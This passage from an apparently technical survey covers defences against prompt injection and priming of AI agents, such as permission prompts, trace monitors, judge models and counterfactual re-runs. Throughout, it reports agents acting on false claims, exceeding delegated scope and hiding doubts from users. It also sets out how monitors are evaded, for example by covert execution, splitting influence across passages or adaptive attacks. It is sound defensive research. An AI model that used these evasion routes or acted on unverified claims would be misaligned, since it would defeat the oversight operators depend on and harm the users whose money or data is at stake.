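Frequent questions probably make this worse. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, 80 of which involved automatic approval. The first study was small, and reports of problems overrepresent failures, so neither figure estimates how common the habit is.

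Asking less often has its own risk. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated users who became more likely to approve with each prompt. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the agent asked about everything and in 62% when it asked about nothing. When it asked only about amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31%, but 25 of those 31 percentage points came from actions that no longer needed a prompt. The ranking of the policies changed with the assumed level of user fatigue, so the simulation is better evidence that the choice of questions matters than that any one policy is best.

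The wording of the prompt also matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the action itself may not contain the information a person needs. The prompt "Pay €480?" omits that the payment depends on an approval nobody has found. Asking the head "Did you approve €480 for this trip?" would be better.

### Using history and stated limits

Past interactions can help an agent infer what its user has delegated. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 300 scenarios in which a user lets an agent handle certain requests from another person but does not list what is excluded. That person then asks for something outside the arrangement. In some runs, one to ten ordinary requests came before this one.

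| Model | Out-of-scope requests carried out, no history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% |

The agents still carried out more than 90% of legitimate requests, so they had not simply become reluctant to act. However, all the earlier requests were legitimate. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that an attacker who shapes the early interactions could shift the agent's view of its delegation, and conversational priming works this way. An agent should therefore use the history to work out what its user authorised, and give little weight to what other people have come to expect.

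An explicit limit from the user can work better than relying on the model to infer what is authorised. In another 100 scenarios, one email thread contained an authorised internal task and an unauthorised request to write to an outsider. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user also said that external messages needed approval, the rates fell to 12%, 0% and 0%. Every external message in this test was unauthorised, so the results don't show how often such a limit would delay messages that the user wanted.

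### When an explanation is the only evidence

Some claims can't be checked against a record. For example, someone asks a chatbot how to impersonate a celebrity on social media, then says the question is for a marketing course. Both an honest student and a fraudster would say this.

In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) measured how much such explanations change a model's answers. Their benchmark, CarryOnBench, released in April 2026, contains 398 requests that look harmful but have a benign purpose. A simulated user continues each conversation. In some conversations the user explains the purpose at least once, and in others the user only objects, rephrases and makes small remarks. One model checks each reply against a list of information that would serve the benign purpose, and another scores its harmfulness from 1 to 5. A conversation counts as harmful if any reply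 scores 4 or more.

The table shows five of the 14 models tested.

| Model | Useful information: first reply | Useful: no explanation | Useful: explanation | Harmful: first reply | Harmful: explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 28.5% | 49.9% | 7.9% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% | 42.8% | 65.4% | 4.3% | 22.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.2% | 17.8% | 37.0% | 13.9% | 31.1% |
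| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 31.4% | 57.4% | 18.1% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6% | 49.6% | 75.2% | 9.4% | 65.0% |

Honest users gained a lot by explaining themselves. Zheng and colleagues report that 13 of the 14 models gave more useful information when users explained their purpose over a conversation than when they included it in the first request. But the conversations averaged four replies, while models could reply only once to the single request, so this doesn't show that explaining gradually works better.

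Longer conversations also offer more chances for a harmful reply, so the explanation did not cause the whole increase in harm. Qwen3-Next-80B's average harm score rose from 1.5 to 3.3 without an explanation, and to 3.9 with one. Conversations that began with a refusal ended up about as harmful as the rest.

Every simulated user had an honest purpose, so the benchmark cannot measure how well a model recognises liars. But a fraudster who typed the same words would get the same replies. The last column therefore also gives an idea of what someone could obtain with a false explanation.

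A detector that treated explanations as a warning sign would penalise honest users for the most effective thing they can do to get a useful reply. Explaining the purpose raised the useful content of the next reply by 16.4 percentage points above the model's average, while challenging the model lowered it by 7.1 points without making the reply any safer.

An agent can often give an answer that is acceptable whether or not the user's explanation is true. A description of how brands copy a celebrity's tone helps the student but is of little use to a fraudster. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest to this, with useful information rising by about 30 percentage points and harmful conversations by 4. Some people, such as a nurse asking about lethal doses, need details that are safe to give only if their explanation is true. An operator could give nurses access through accounts that a hospital has verified,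 although this takes time and requires them to reveal who they are.

### A procedure for acting on claims

Zhao and colleagues propose a standard that fits these cases. Before an agent acts, each claim behind the action should meet one of three conditions: the evidence shows that it is true, the user has settled it when asked, or the agent discloses the doubt while the user can still undo the action. For payments and other important actions, an operator can turn this into a procedure:

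1. State the exact action, including the amount and the recipient.
2. List the claims that must be true for the action to be authorised. Ignore claims that only make the request more sympathetic.
3. For each claim, find a record or person that could confirm it and that the sender does not control.
4. Check the records, and make sure that the details match this case.
5. Ask about any claim that the records leave open, and put the question to someone who knows the answer.
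6. Act only if every claim is confirmed or someone with the authority to do so has approved the action despite the doubt. Otherwise decline, or take a step that the user can reverse and disclose what remains unconfirmed.
7. Update each claim's entry in the list that the detector keeps across sessions.

Software should handle the disclosure in step 6. When Zhao and colleagues gave 13 agents a way to undo their actions, 12 acted despite signs of a second matching record, and 11 of those told the user about it in no more than half of the runs. Step 7 also needs software, because Hu (2026) found in *Silence Is Endorsement* that models often drop the warning that a claim is unverified when they shorten notes for memory.

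For the travel refund, the agent would list three claims: the employee took the trip, the bank account is the employee's, and the head approved €480. The booking system confirms the trip and payroll confirms the account, but the approval system has no entry for the trip. The agent asks the head, who replies that she approved €300. It pays €300 and records the difference. The false claim may be attempted fraud or a mistake about the amount, but the agent does not have to determine which before it pays.

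## Watching what the agent does

Checking the €480 travel refund against an approval worked whether or not the employee had lied. Behavioural monitoring extends this approach to everything an agent does, so it can catch priming that no filter would detect. This works only if a primed agent behaves differently from one acting on legitimate context.

### From a trace to an alert

Monitoring has four steps. Software logs each tool call with its parameters, result and time. The operator defines which behaviour is normal or authorised. The monitor scores new calls against that definition. If a suspicious action would be hard to undo, software holds it until a person or a further check releases it.

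The log should come from software that sits between the agent and its tools, because a primed agent might leave steps out of its own account. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) collects traces at such a gateway and does not need the agent's prompts or reasoning.

Normal behaviour and authorised behaviour can differ. A refund on a fifty-day-old order is unusual even when a supervisor has approved it, so a monitor that looks for unusual behaviour will flag some legitimate refunds. If the agent has been paying out on invented exceptions for months, those refunds look normal but are still unauthorised.

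Having a strong model check every action would be slow and expensive. *FinHarness* (2026), a monitoring system for finance agents, scores each proposed tool call before it runs and uses the last five scores to decide whether a cheaper or a stronger language model should check the call. Recent risky steps can therefore affect how closely it examines the next one.

### Rules on dangerous actions

OpenAI uses source-sink analysis to decide which actions need a rule. A source is a way to influence the agent, such as a web page it reads. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. An attacker needs both, so an operator can let the agent read untrusted pages and send messages, but check the messages it sends after reading such a page.

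Safe Url, OpenAI's check on outgoing information, works regardless of how the agent was persuaded, but it covers only one kind of sink. A web address can carry data to whoever runs the site, so an attacker may try to get an agent to add a customer's name to a link and open it. When Safe Url detects this, either the user sees the information and decides whether to send it, or the agent has to find another way to continue. It also covers navigation and bookmarks in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, and searches and navigation in its Deep Research tool.

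Some legitimate tasks will also trigger the check, since an agent can't book a table without giving the restaurant a name. The confirmation is only useful if users read it, and OpenAI does not report how often Safe Url catches leaks or interrupts legitimate tasks.

Safe Url would not stop the shop's refund, because no private information leaves the conversation. A similar rule for payments could hold any refund that follows a message from a customer, but at a support desk that would be every refund. The rule needs another condition, such as an amount above a limit or an exception that isn't in the shop's records. Source-sink analysis can identify payments as the action to control, but the operator still has to supply the facts that separate good payments from bad ones.

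Rules about single calls can also miss harmful combinations. *SafetyDrift* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the customer database, reads emails containing personal details, saves them to a file and sends the summary through an external email service. Each step is reasonable, but together they may leak personal data.

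*SafetyDrift* tracks how much data the agent has accessed, how powerful its tools have become and whether its actions are reversible. It combines these into a risk state and uses an absorbing Markov chain to predict violations. This is a model of movement between states in which some states, here a violation or a safe finish, are final. If *P*(*i*, *j*) is the probability of moving from state *i* to state *j*, the probability *v*(*i*) of eventually reaching a violation satisfies

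*v*(*i*) = Σ *P*(*i*, *j*) *v*(*j*),

with *v* = 1 for a violation and *v* = 0 for a safe finish.

In an invented example, an agent that has opened the external email tool leaks data half the time and otherwise finishes safely. An agent that has only read personal data opens that tool next in 30% of cases, keeps reading in 10% and finishes safely in 60%. Its probability of a leak is 0.30 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.10), or about 17%. An operator could intervene at this point, before any violation. But an honest task that needs the same data passes through the same state, so a low threshold for intervening would interrupt it too.

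### Learning from example traces

An operator who can't list every dangerous sequence can train a monitor on examples. TraceAegis, for example, starts from normal traces only. One of its test agents directs patients to hospital departments. The agent extracts keywords from a patient's symptoms, looks up suitable departments and then asks each department for a checklist.

An algorithm assigns each tool to a level based on the order of the calls in past traces. Tools that appear in either order, such as the checklists for orthopaedics and psychiatry, share a level. The software then splits the traces into short sequences that run down the levels, and a language model summarises when each sequence occurs, for example that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. A new trace fails the first check if it contains a sequence that isn't in the past traces. It fails the second if the sequence is there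 but the circumstances don't fit the summary, as when foot pain leads to the ear, nose and throat department.

Liu, Ruan and colleagues tested this on the hospital agent and a procurement agent, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces for each. Using DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, TraceAegis caught 96.3% of the hospital agent's abnormal traces, compared with 77.7% when DeepSeek-V3 judged the traces without the profile. The reported precision of 96.7% and the reported accuracy together imply that half the test traces were abnormal and that the false-positive rate was about 3.3%. If only 1% of traces were abnormal, precision would be about 23%.

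In a security exercise at a technology company, TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 traces with a deliberately disrupted sequence. This is a true-positive rate of 94.3%, although Liu, Ruan and colleagues call it accuracy, and it does not measure false alarms.

For the shop, such a profile could flag a late refund issued without the usual lookup. If the agent did the lookup, found no exception and paid anyway, the order of calls would be normal, and only the second check could catch it. The profile would also flag a new but legitimate procedure until the operator updated it. Since TraceAegis analyses logged traces after the run, any alert would come after the payment.

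*TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor to intervene while the agent is running. The researchers took 31,742 good traces from tasks such as mathematics, coding and web navigation, inserted an error into a copy of each and had a language model continue from there. The errors made the agent fail, waste steps or carry on when it should have stopped. Because the researchers chose where each error went, they could train a small model, Qwen3-4B, both to recognise a faulty trace and to find its first faulty step. They report that it outperformed general-purpose models at both.

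TrajAD checks the trace at fixed intervals. When it finds an error, the software returns the agent to the state before the faulty step and lets it try again. This works better for a coding mistake than for a refund that a customer has primed the agent to give. The agent may send the money between two checks, and rolling back the agent may not reverse the transfer. Even if the monitor intervenes in time, the customer's false claim probably came before the faulty step, so the agent retries with that claim still in its context.

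TrajAD also transferred badly in *ProjGuard* (Contreras, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026), which adapted it to a GPT-5.2 agent that operated a computer while exposed to prompt injections. Unsafe runs rose from 16% without a monitor to 20% with TrajAD, and completed tasks fell from 59% to 54%. Contreras and colleagues suggest that badly timed interventions may be responsible, but they did not measure the timing. The errors in TrajAD's training data did not come from attackers, so these results may reflect its use for a different purpose more than its ability to find ordinary mistakes.

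*DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), by contrast, trains a detector on examples of attacks. In its 12,536 synthetic traces, each step is labelled as benign, as the arrival of an injection, as serving the attacker, or as resisting an injection. For each step, the detector receives a numerical representation of the text and four features, such as whether the agent contacted an outside email address. It then compares the steps with one another and labels both the whole trace and each step.

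The baseline in the table is a simple classifier that uses counts of things like suspicious words and outside recipients.

| Traces in the test | Number | Flagged by baseline | Flagged by DriftNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent serves the attacker until the end | 450 | 90.2% | 99.8% |
| Agent complies briefly, then recovers | 208 | 11.1% | 98.6% |
| Agent complies several steps later | 117 | 17.1% | 93.2% |
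| Agent resists the injection | 218 | 17.0% | 0% |
| Ordinary trace | 525 | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Legitimate trace that resembles an attack | 204 | 8.3% | 2.9% |

DriftNet flagged none of the resisted attacks, so on this test it distinguished attacks that succeeded from those that failed. It also found the exact step where the injection arrived in 98.7% of attacked traces, which would help an operator decide what to undo. Its overall false-positive rate was about 1.5%. If 1% of traces contained a successful attack, roughly 40% of the traces it flagged would be ones where an attack had succeeded.

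These results may not carry over to real agents. One language model generated all the traces, which had only 3 to 11 steps. The names of people and companies also made the labels much easier to predict. Guessing each trace's label from its fictional setting was right 86.9% of the time, compared with 55.0% for always guessing "not attacked". DriftNet processes those names too, although they can't explain how it finds the exact step within a trace.

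DriftNet's 12 misses are more informative about priming. In 11 of them, the agent took an internal action, such as freezing a card, without contacting anyone outside. In nine, the text that supposedly carried the attack contained no recognisable instruction. Pinjari and Saint-Germain reasonably treat these nine as at least partly errors in the data, but priming often contains no recognisable instruction either. If priming led an agent to refund an existing customer, DriftNet would have little to detect.

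DriftNet also scores completed logs. Pinjari and Saint-Germain propose running it on each growing log to raise alerts earlier, but have not tested this.

### A second model as judge

A second language model can compare each action with the user's task or with a safety policy, without training on traces. Contreras and colleagues tried both on the same computer-use tasks. They also tested ProjGuard, which uses a calculation that takes little compute to decide when to call the second model. It converts the words the agent has written so far into 2,048 numbers, combines them into one score and checks whether that score is closer to the average for safe or unsafe runs. When the risk is high, ProjGuard calls GPT-5.4 to propose the next action.

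| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 59% | – |
| Judge asks at every step whether the action is safe | 2% | 66% | 708 |
| Judge asks at every step whether the action fits the task | 6% | 59% | 689 |
| ProjGuard | 3% | 65% | 6 |

Asking about safety worked better than asking about the task. ProjGuard performed nearly as well as the safety judge with far fewer calls, but its 784 test runs and 196 training runs were variants of the same 50 tasks, which makes the test easier. Some of the improvement may also come from letting GPT-5.4 take over from GPT-5.2 rather than from detecting attacks.

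Neither question alone would expose the refund attack, because paying refunds is part of a support agent's task and is not inherently unsafe. If the judge saw only the shop's policy and the proposed payment, the customer's false claim could not influence it, but the judge would also reject real exceptions unless it could look them up.

### From a good test score to a 92% false-positive rate

*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) describes a prompt-injection monitor that failed when its inputs became more varied. The monitor learned the statistics of a model's normal responses and flagged responses that deviated from them. It had an AUROC of 0.82 on held-out test data, but on realistically diverse inputs it flagged 92% of legitimate responses.

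The monitor had used one baseline for all prompts, so a normal answer to an unusual question could look abnormal. Yin then compared each response only with normal responses to the same prompt, which the paper calls a "probe" (unrelated to activation probes). The false-positive rate fell to 30%, and the monitor still caught every strong attack. Adding a numerical representation of each response's meaning let it catch 75% of the weaker attacks without raising the false-positive rate.

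Even a 30% false-alert rate is far too high for the shop, because it would produce 2,970 false alerts among the 9,900 legitimate sessions in the earlier example. The shop's customers also rarely send identical messages, so the operator would need a baseline for each kind of request, such as late refunds or address changes, and requests of the same kind would still vary a lot.

Yin also tested "covert execution", in which the model carries out an injected instruction but its response shows no sign of it. The monitor caught 60% of these attacks whichever features it used. But one set of features had roughly doubled the false-positive rate, to about 60%, so with those features the monitor flagged covert attacks about as often as legitimate responses. A monitor that logs tool calls has an advantage here, because the trace will show a hidden payment even if the agent's reply doesn't mention it.

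### How visible priming is in one session

When priming causes no forbidden action, a monitor may have to rely on small changes in ordinary behaviour. The web research experiment by Jeong and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how much one session can reveal. Runs averaged 61.5 seconds after neutral text and 95.9 after persuasive text, with standard deviations of 47.4 and 71.0. Dividing the difference between the averages by the combined standard deviation gives the standardised difference:

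*d* = (95.9 − 61.5) / √((47.4² + 71.0²) / 2) ≈ 0.57.

If durations followed a normal distribution, the AUROC would be

Φ(*d* / √2) ≈ 0.66,

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. A monitor that used only duration would therefore rank a persuaded run above a neutral one about two times in three. A threshold of 139 seconds would flag 5% of neutral runs and 27% of persuaded ones. If 1% of sessions were manipulated, only about one alert in twenty would be correct.

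These figures are calculated from the published averages, not measured on a detector. The calculation assumes that durations are normally distributed, which would give roughly one run in ten a negative duration. Real durations cannot be negative and are skewed because a few runs can take very long, so the true AUROC could be higher or lower.

The neutral text also made the agent faster, which makes priming look easier to detect. If the persuaded runs were instead compared with runs that had no added text, which averaged 83.1 seconds, the AUROC would be only about 0.55, assuming both sets of runs varied equally.

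Detection becomes easier when the same priming affects many sessions, for example through a false note in the agent's memory. Under the original assumptions, averaging ten independent sessions would raise *d* to about 1.8 and the AUROC to about 0.90. However, a slowdown detected this way could also come from harder tasks or slow websites.

### Manipulation inside permitted calls

A primed research agent might consult three websites that share one view instead of six that disagree. Every visit is permitted, and the report may be accurate about the sources it cites. A monitor that checks for dangerous tools or unusual sequences would probably find nothing wrong.

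The same can happen with the parameters of a tool call. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) studies how traits stored in an agent's memory, such as impatience or concern about costs, affect tasks where they don't apply. In its benchmark of 105 scenarios, these memories shifted tool calls across seven leading models. The method finds the shifts by comparing each parameter with its values in five baseline runs. Without such a comparison, a cheaper option or a shorter time limit could look like a reasonable choice.

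Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026) show in *AgentDrift* how recommendations can change while an operator's usual measure stays almost the same. (DriftNet's training data has the same name but is unrelated.) They replayed ten users' 23-turn conversations with a stock-advice agent, once with correct market data and once with manipulated data. In the main test, they reversed every stock's 1-to-5 risk score, adjusted other figures to match and added misleading headlines. The agent then used its normal tools and produced the ranked list the user had asked for.

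NDCG, the usual quality score for ranked lists, is higher when stocks that experts rate highly are near the top. It ignores how much risk the user wants to take, so replacing a safe stock with a risky one that has a similar rating barely changes the score. Wu and colleagues therefore also calculated a version that gives no credit for stocks above the user's risk limit.

| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Correct data | Manipulated data |
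|---|---|---|
| Usual quality score | 0.744 | 0.723 |
| Score with no credit for unsuitable stocks | 0.467 | 0.290 |

Across seven models, 65% to 93% of turns with manipulated data included at least one stock that was too risky for the user. But so did 46% to 78% of turns with correct data, partly because the agent had only ten stocks to choose from. An operator who raised an alert for every unsuitable stock would therefore flag many, and often most, of the unmanipulated turns.

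Checking the tool's data worked better against the crude attack, which fully reversed the risk scores. A monitor that compared the scores with an independent reference caught this attack every time. But when Wu and colleagues changed each score by at most one level and left out the headlines, the monitor missed the attack, and 93.9% of turns still included an unsuitable stock.

They also claim that misleading headlines alone changed the recommendations significantly, which would be a serious problem for any monitor that checks numbers. The evidence for this claim is weak, because the headlines changed Claude's lists hardly more than running the agent again did. On a scale from 0 (identical lists) to 1, the headlines shifted the lists by 0.176 on average. Repeated runs on correct data differed by 0.174 to 0.230 for models accessed through an online service, and the paper's other figures imply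 that Claude's value was 0.174.

The agents did not compensate for the weak monitors. No agent openly questioned whether the data was reliable in any of the 1,563 turns with manipulated data. A later version of the study, *Sell Me This Stock*, reports that Claude Sonnet noticed a problem in about 2% of turns but did not change its recommendations. Asking an agent to check its own answer failed because the check used the same manipulated data.

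Another check used the model's own knowledge of the stocks. On one leading model, it flagged the manipulation in at least 99% of turns, but the recommendations were no more suitable overall. This is a reason not to rely on warnings alone. FinHarness, for example, adds warnings about a user's messages to the agent's instructions and leaves the agent to decide whether to refuse, replan or approve. For important actions, it is safer to have software block the call until an outside check has passed.

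*Sell Me This Stock* recommends a suitability check that uses data the agent cannot influence, much like the shop's lookup of recorded exceptions. There is often no such record to check a research summary or a product recommendation against, and a single trace can't show whether the agent would have made the same choice without the priming.

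## Re-running the agent without the suspect context

An operator can test whether the agent would have made the same choice without the priming by re-running it with the suspect context removed. This counterfactual re-run combines inspecting the input with watching the behaviour, because priming is an effect of text on behaviour and the operator changes one to observe the other.

The procedure has four steps:

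1. Choose a suspect passage, and find every reply or note in which the agent repeated it.
2. Make a second version of the context that leaves this material out or replaces it with neutral text of equal length.
3. Run the agent repeatedly on both versions from the same point, with simulated tools so that no money moves.
4. Compare how often it takes the action.

It is safest to try both removing the passage and replacing it with neutral text, since neutral text can also have effects. The model version and sampling settings should match the live agent's. Stopping each run at the first payment or refusal simplifies the simulation, because the simulator rarely has to generate a result for a call that the live agent never made.

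### Fourteen refunds against five

Suppose the shop's operator tests the customer's remark about an agreed exception, with 20 runs of each version.

| | Agent pays | Agent declines |
|---|---|---|
| With the remark | 14 | 6 |
| Without the remark | 5 | 15 |

Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. If the remark had no effect, the 19 payments would be spread at random over the 40 runs. The probability that exactly *k* of them fall in the 20 runs with the remark is

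C(20, *k*) × C(20, 19 − *k*) / C(40, 19),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Adding up the results for *k* = 14 to 19 gives *p* ≈ 0.005, or 0.010 if equally uneven splits in the other direction also count.

This is good evidence that the remark makes this agent more likely to pay in this conversation. The size of the effect is much less certain, because the observed difference of 45 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14 to 66. The test doesn't prove that the live payment depended on the remark, because the agent sometimes pays without it. If the observed rates are right, at least 9 in 14 of the payments made with the remark would not have happened without it, but the others might have.

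The numbers would be the same if a supervisor really had agreed to the exception, so the test shows that the context influenced the agent but not that the influence was illegitimate. The operator can still use the test to find which claim the payment depends on, then check that claim in the shop's records.

### How many runs a subtle effect needs

Twenty runs per version were enough here because the effect was large. If the remark raised the payment rate from 25% to only 35%, the operator would need about 260 runs per version for an 80% chance of detecting the increase with a 5% one-sided false-positive rate.

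For a measurement such as execution time, the approximate number of runs per version is

*n* = 2(1.645 + 0.842)² / *d*²,

where *d* is the standardised difference, and 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to the same 5% and 80%. The web research experiment by Jeong and colleagues gave a *d* of 0.57 between persuasive and neutral text, which requires about 38 runs per version. At the average durations in that experiment, those 76 runs would take about an hour and 40 minutes one after another. Compared with no added text, *d* is only about 0.20, and the number rises to about 300 per version.

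### Defences that re-run the agent automatically

Researchers have built this kind of test into defences against prompt injection, usually with a single re-run or calculation per step. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) changes the user's request and keeps the suspect text. At each step, it runs the agent a second time on all the tool results so far, with the task of summarising them and carrying out any instructions they contain. If the original run then proposes a tool call that closely resembles one from the second run, the defence stops the agent, because a call that appears whatever the user asked for probably came from the tool results.

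On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted instructions, MELON had a false-positive rate of 9.28% with GPT-4o. All nine false alerts occurred on tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source. Of 66 attacks that evaded detection, 73% achieved their aim through the agent's written answer rather than a tool call.

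*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does the opposite, keeping the user's request and weakening the outside text. A language model rewrites commands and structured data in the tool results as plain third-person statements, so "you should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says the report should be sent. The agent then chooses its next step again using the rewritten results, with its earlier actions held fixed so that the two runs can't diverge before that step. A tool call passes if the second run produces the same call, or a similar one that another model classifies as consistent with the user's task.

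Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, save time by testing only privileged actions, such as sending or writing, and by calculating probabilities instead of running the agent again. For a proposed action *Y* and context *C*, the support from a passage *X* is

Δ(*X*) = log *P*(*Y* | *C*) − log *P*(*Y* | *C* without *X*).

A smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, estimates these probabilities because many providers don't reveal them. If any tool result supports the action more than the user's request does, CausalArmor cleans that result, deletes the agent's later reasoning and has the agent choose again.

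| Defence and test | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed without attacks | Cost compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELON, GPT-4o on AgentDojo | 16.1% → 0.2% | 80.4% → 68.0% | About 2 times the model calls |
| AttriGuard, Gemini 2.5 Flash on AgentDojo | 16.9% → 0% | 57.6% → 67.4% | 2.8 times the running time |
| CausalArmor, Gemini 3 Pro on DoomArena | 88.9% → 3.7% | 73.6% → 71.0% | 1.4 times the running time |

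The rows use different models and attacks, so they don't rank the defences, and they show attack success rather than true-positive rates.

He and colleagues later let an automated attacker revise its text up to 200 times per case, with full knowledge of the defence. On Gemini, the attacker succeeded in 82.0% of 61 cases against MELON and 6.6% against AttriGuard.

### When priming works with the user's request

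MELON assumes that a successful attack makes the agent's action independent of the user's task. AttriGuard and CausalArmor make weaker assumptions, but they too look for outside text that replaces the user's request as the main cause of the action. Priming can instead influence the action together with the request. The agent pays the late refund because the customer asks for it and because the agent believes that someone agreed to an exception.

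Suppose the agent retrieves a document containing the false exception. In MELON's masked run, the agent would see a statement about an exception but no instruction to pay, so it would probably make no payment and MELON would raise no alert. AttriGuard's rewriting is meant to preserve facts, so the agent would still read about the exception and could well pay in both runs.

The refund figures give a rough estimate of how CausalArmor would treat the payment. The claim's support for the payment is log(0.70 / 0.25), or about 1.0. If the agent would pay in only 1% of runs without a refund request, the request's support is log(0.70 / 0.01), or about 4.2. CausalArmor would let the payment through because the request supports it far more than the claim does, even though the claim nearly triples the payment rate.

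The successful attacks on AttriGuard support this concern. In every one, the attacker wanted the agent to visit a particular website, which was a plausible step in the user's task. A hint that the site had more information could be enough, and it contained no command for the rewriting to weaken. He and colleagues also excluded cases in which the user lets outside text fully determine the action, and attacks that only change what the agent writes.

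All three defences treat the user's words as trusted, and in the shop the user is the customer. An operator would have to adapt the defences by keeping the customer's request fixed and testing the claims in it separately. The design in *AgentSentry* (2026) could help. It re-runs the agent with four combinations of inputs, pairing the original or a masked request with the original or cleaned tool content. If the cleaning removed the false claim of an exception, comparing the runs could show that the agent pays only when given both the request and the claim. But the results would be the same if the exception were real.

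### Legitimate information that looks like an attack

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, measured this problem with 24 constructed cases. In their example, a user asks an agent to send money to Alice. The user supplies Alice's account number in one version, and a legitimate banking tool supplies it in the other. The payment is identical and equally authorised in both.

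Researchers testing CausalArmor had no released code, so they reconstructed its score from the paper and calculated it with two models. Moving the account number to the tool made the payment look more like an attack in all 24 cases with both models. On average, this harmless change affected the score more than replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one. At a threshold that flagged none of the authorised actions, the score caught only 25% of unauthorised ones with one model and 37.5% with the other.

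In testing, AttriGuard itself blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. AttriGuard passes an action without further review if it exactly matches one from the second run, and 57.5% of unauthorised actions passed this way, compared with 29.2% of authorised ones.

AttriGuard did better in complete runs on 14 existing benchmark tasks. When outside text conflicted with the user's request, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 24.3% of runs without AttriGuard and 2.9% with it. But AttriGuard also blocked an authorised action nine times in those runs, and the agent never went on to achieve what the user had authorised. Checking the claim is therefore a better response to a positive re-run than blocking the action outright.

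### Priming spread over many turns

Removing one passage may not change the agent's behaviour if other passages have the same effect. Suppose the customer mentions the exception in three messages. The agent pays in 25% of runs with none of these messages, 65% with any one, and 70% with two or all three. Removing any single message leaves the rate at 70%, so someone who tested each message separately would wrongly conclude that none of them had an effect. Removing all three lowers the rate to 25%.

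The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides a joint effect among its parts by averaging each part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. Here, whichever message is added first raises the rate by 40 points, the second raises it by 5 and the third adds nothing. Each message comes first, second and third equally often, so each gets a share of 15 points. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses a Shapley estimate for steps that interact in an agent's run.

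The full calculation requires every combination of messages, which means 8 versions for three messages and 1,024 for ten. At 20 runs per version, ten messages would require 20,480 runs. It takes fewer runs to remove all the suspect messages at once and divide them into smaller groups only if the agent's behaviour changes. This also reduces false positives, because ten independent tests at the 5% level have about a 40% chance of producing at least one when no message has an effect.

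Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could weaken their signal by splitting the influence across several passages. Their results also show why the operator has to remove the agent's own repetitions. When CausalArmor cleaned the suspect text but left the agent's later reasoning in place, the average attack success rate rose from 0.29% to 1.75%. In the shop, a reply such as "since you have an approved exception" would carry the claim into the cleaned version.

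Sometimes nobody can identify which passages to remove. Replacing the whole earlier conversation would still show whether it affects the agent's behaviour, but would remove facts the agent needs, such as the order number, along with any false claim. A change in behaviour would therefore give the operator a reason to investigate, but would not show which passage caused it.

### Before an irreversible action

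Forty runs for every message would take far too much compute, but an operator could do a few before a large payment. A single re-run is only weak evidence, though. Suppose the agent has proposed a refund, and the operator re-runs it once without the remark and raises an alert if it doesn't pay. At the rates in the refund example, the operator would raise an alert 75% of the time. But if the remark had no effect and the agent paid in 70% of runs either way, the operator would still raise an alert 30% of the time.

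With five re-runs, and an alert if the agent pays in at most one of them, the false-positive rate falls sharply to 3%, but the detection rate also falls, to 63%, so the operator misses more real effects. The 3% applies only if the remark has no effect on the agent's decision. A genuine approval does have an effect, so it will still cause alerts. If the payment obviously depends on an exception, looking up the exception takes less work, so the operator can save re-runs for cases where it isn't clear which claim matters.

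### Investigating afterwards

After an incident, the operator has time for more runs but has to recreate the agent's situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, recommend restoring a saved state from the middle of the run, changing only the history the agent sees, and continuing from there. They also recommend measuring how closely the restored run matches the original.

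Their own test shows why. They saved 24 states in a simulated environment where tools sometimes failed at random, then continued from each using a fixed program instead of a language model. The restored runs differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time, because the saved states left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Restored copies always agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have revealed the error. The final outcomes never differed, and the test does not show whether such errors would change a language model's behaviour.

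An investigator can also keep the passage and change who appears to have said it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a 2026 experiment by Chen and colleagues, who moved identical false claims from the model's own reasoning to a user, tool or memory. Models then explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often. In the refund case, the investigator could attribute the exception first to the customer and then to a supervisor. If the payment rate stayed the same, the agent would be ignoring who made the claim.

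The result also depends on where the re-run starts. Suppose the false exception led the agent to mark the order as eligible at turn four. If the investigator deletes the claim but restarts from turn nine, the order will still be marked as eligible. The agent might then pay in both versions, and the claim would seem harmless. To measure the claim's full effect, the investigator has to restart before the agent first acted on it, or undo the change to the order as well.

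## Reading the model's internal activations

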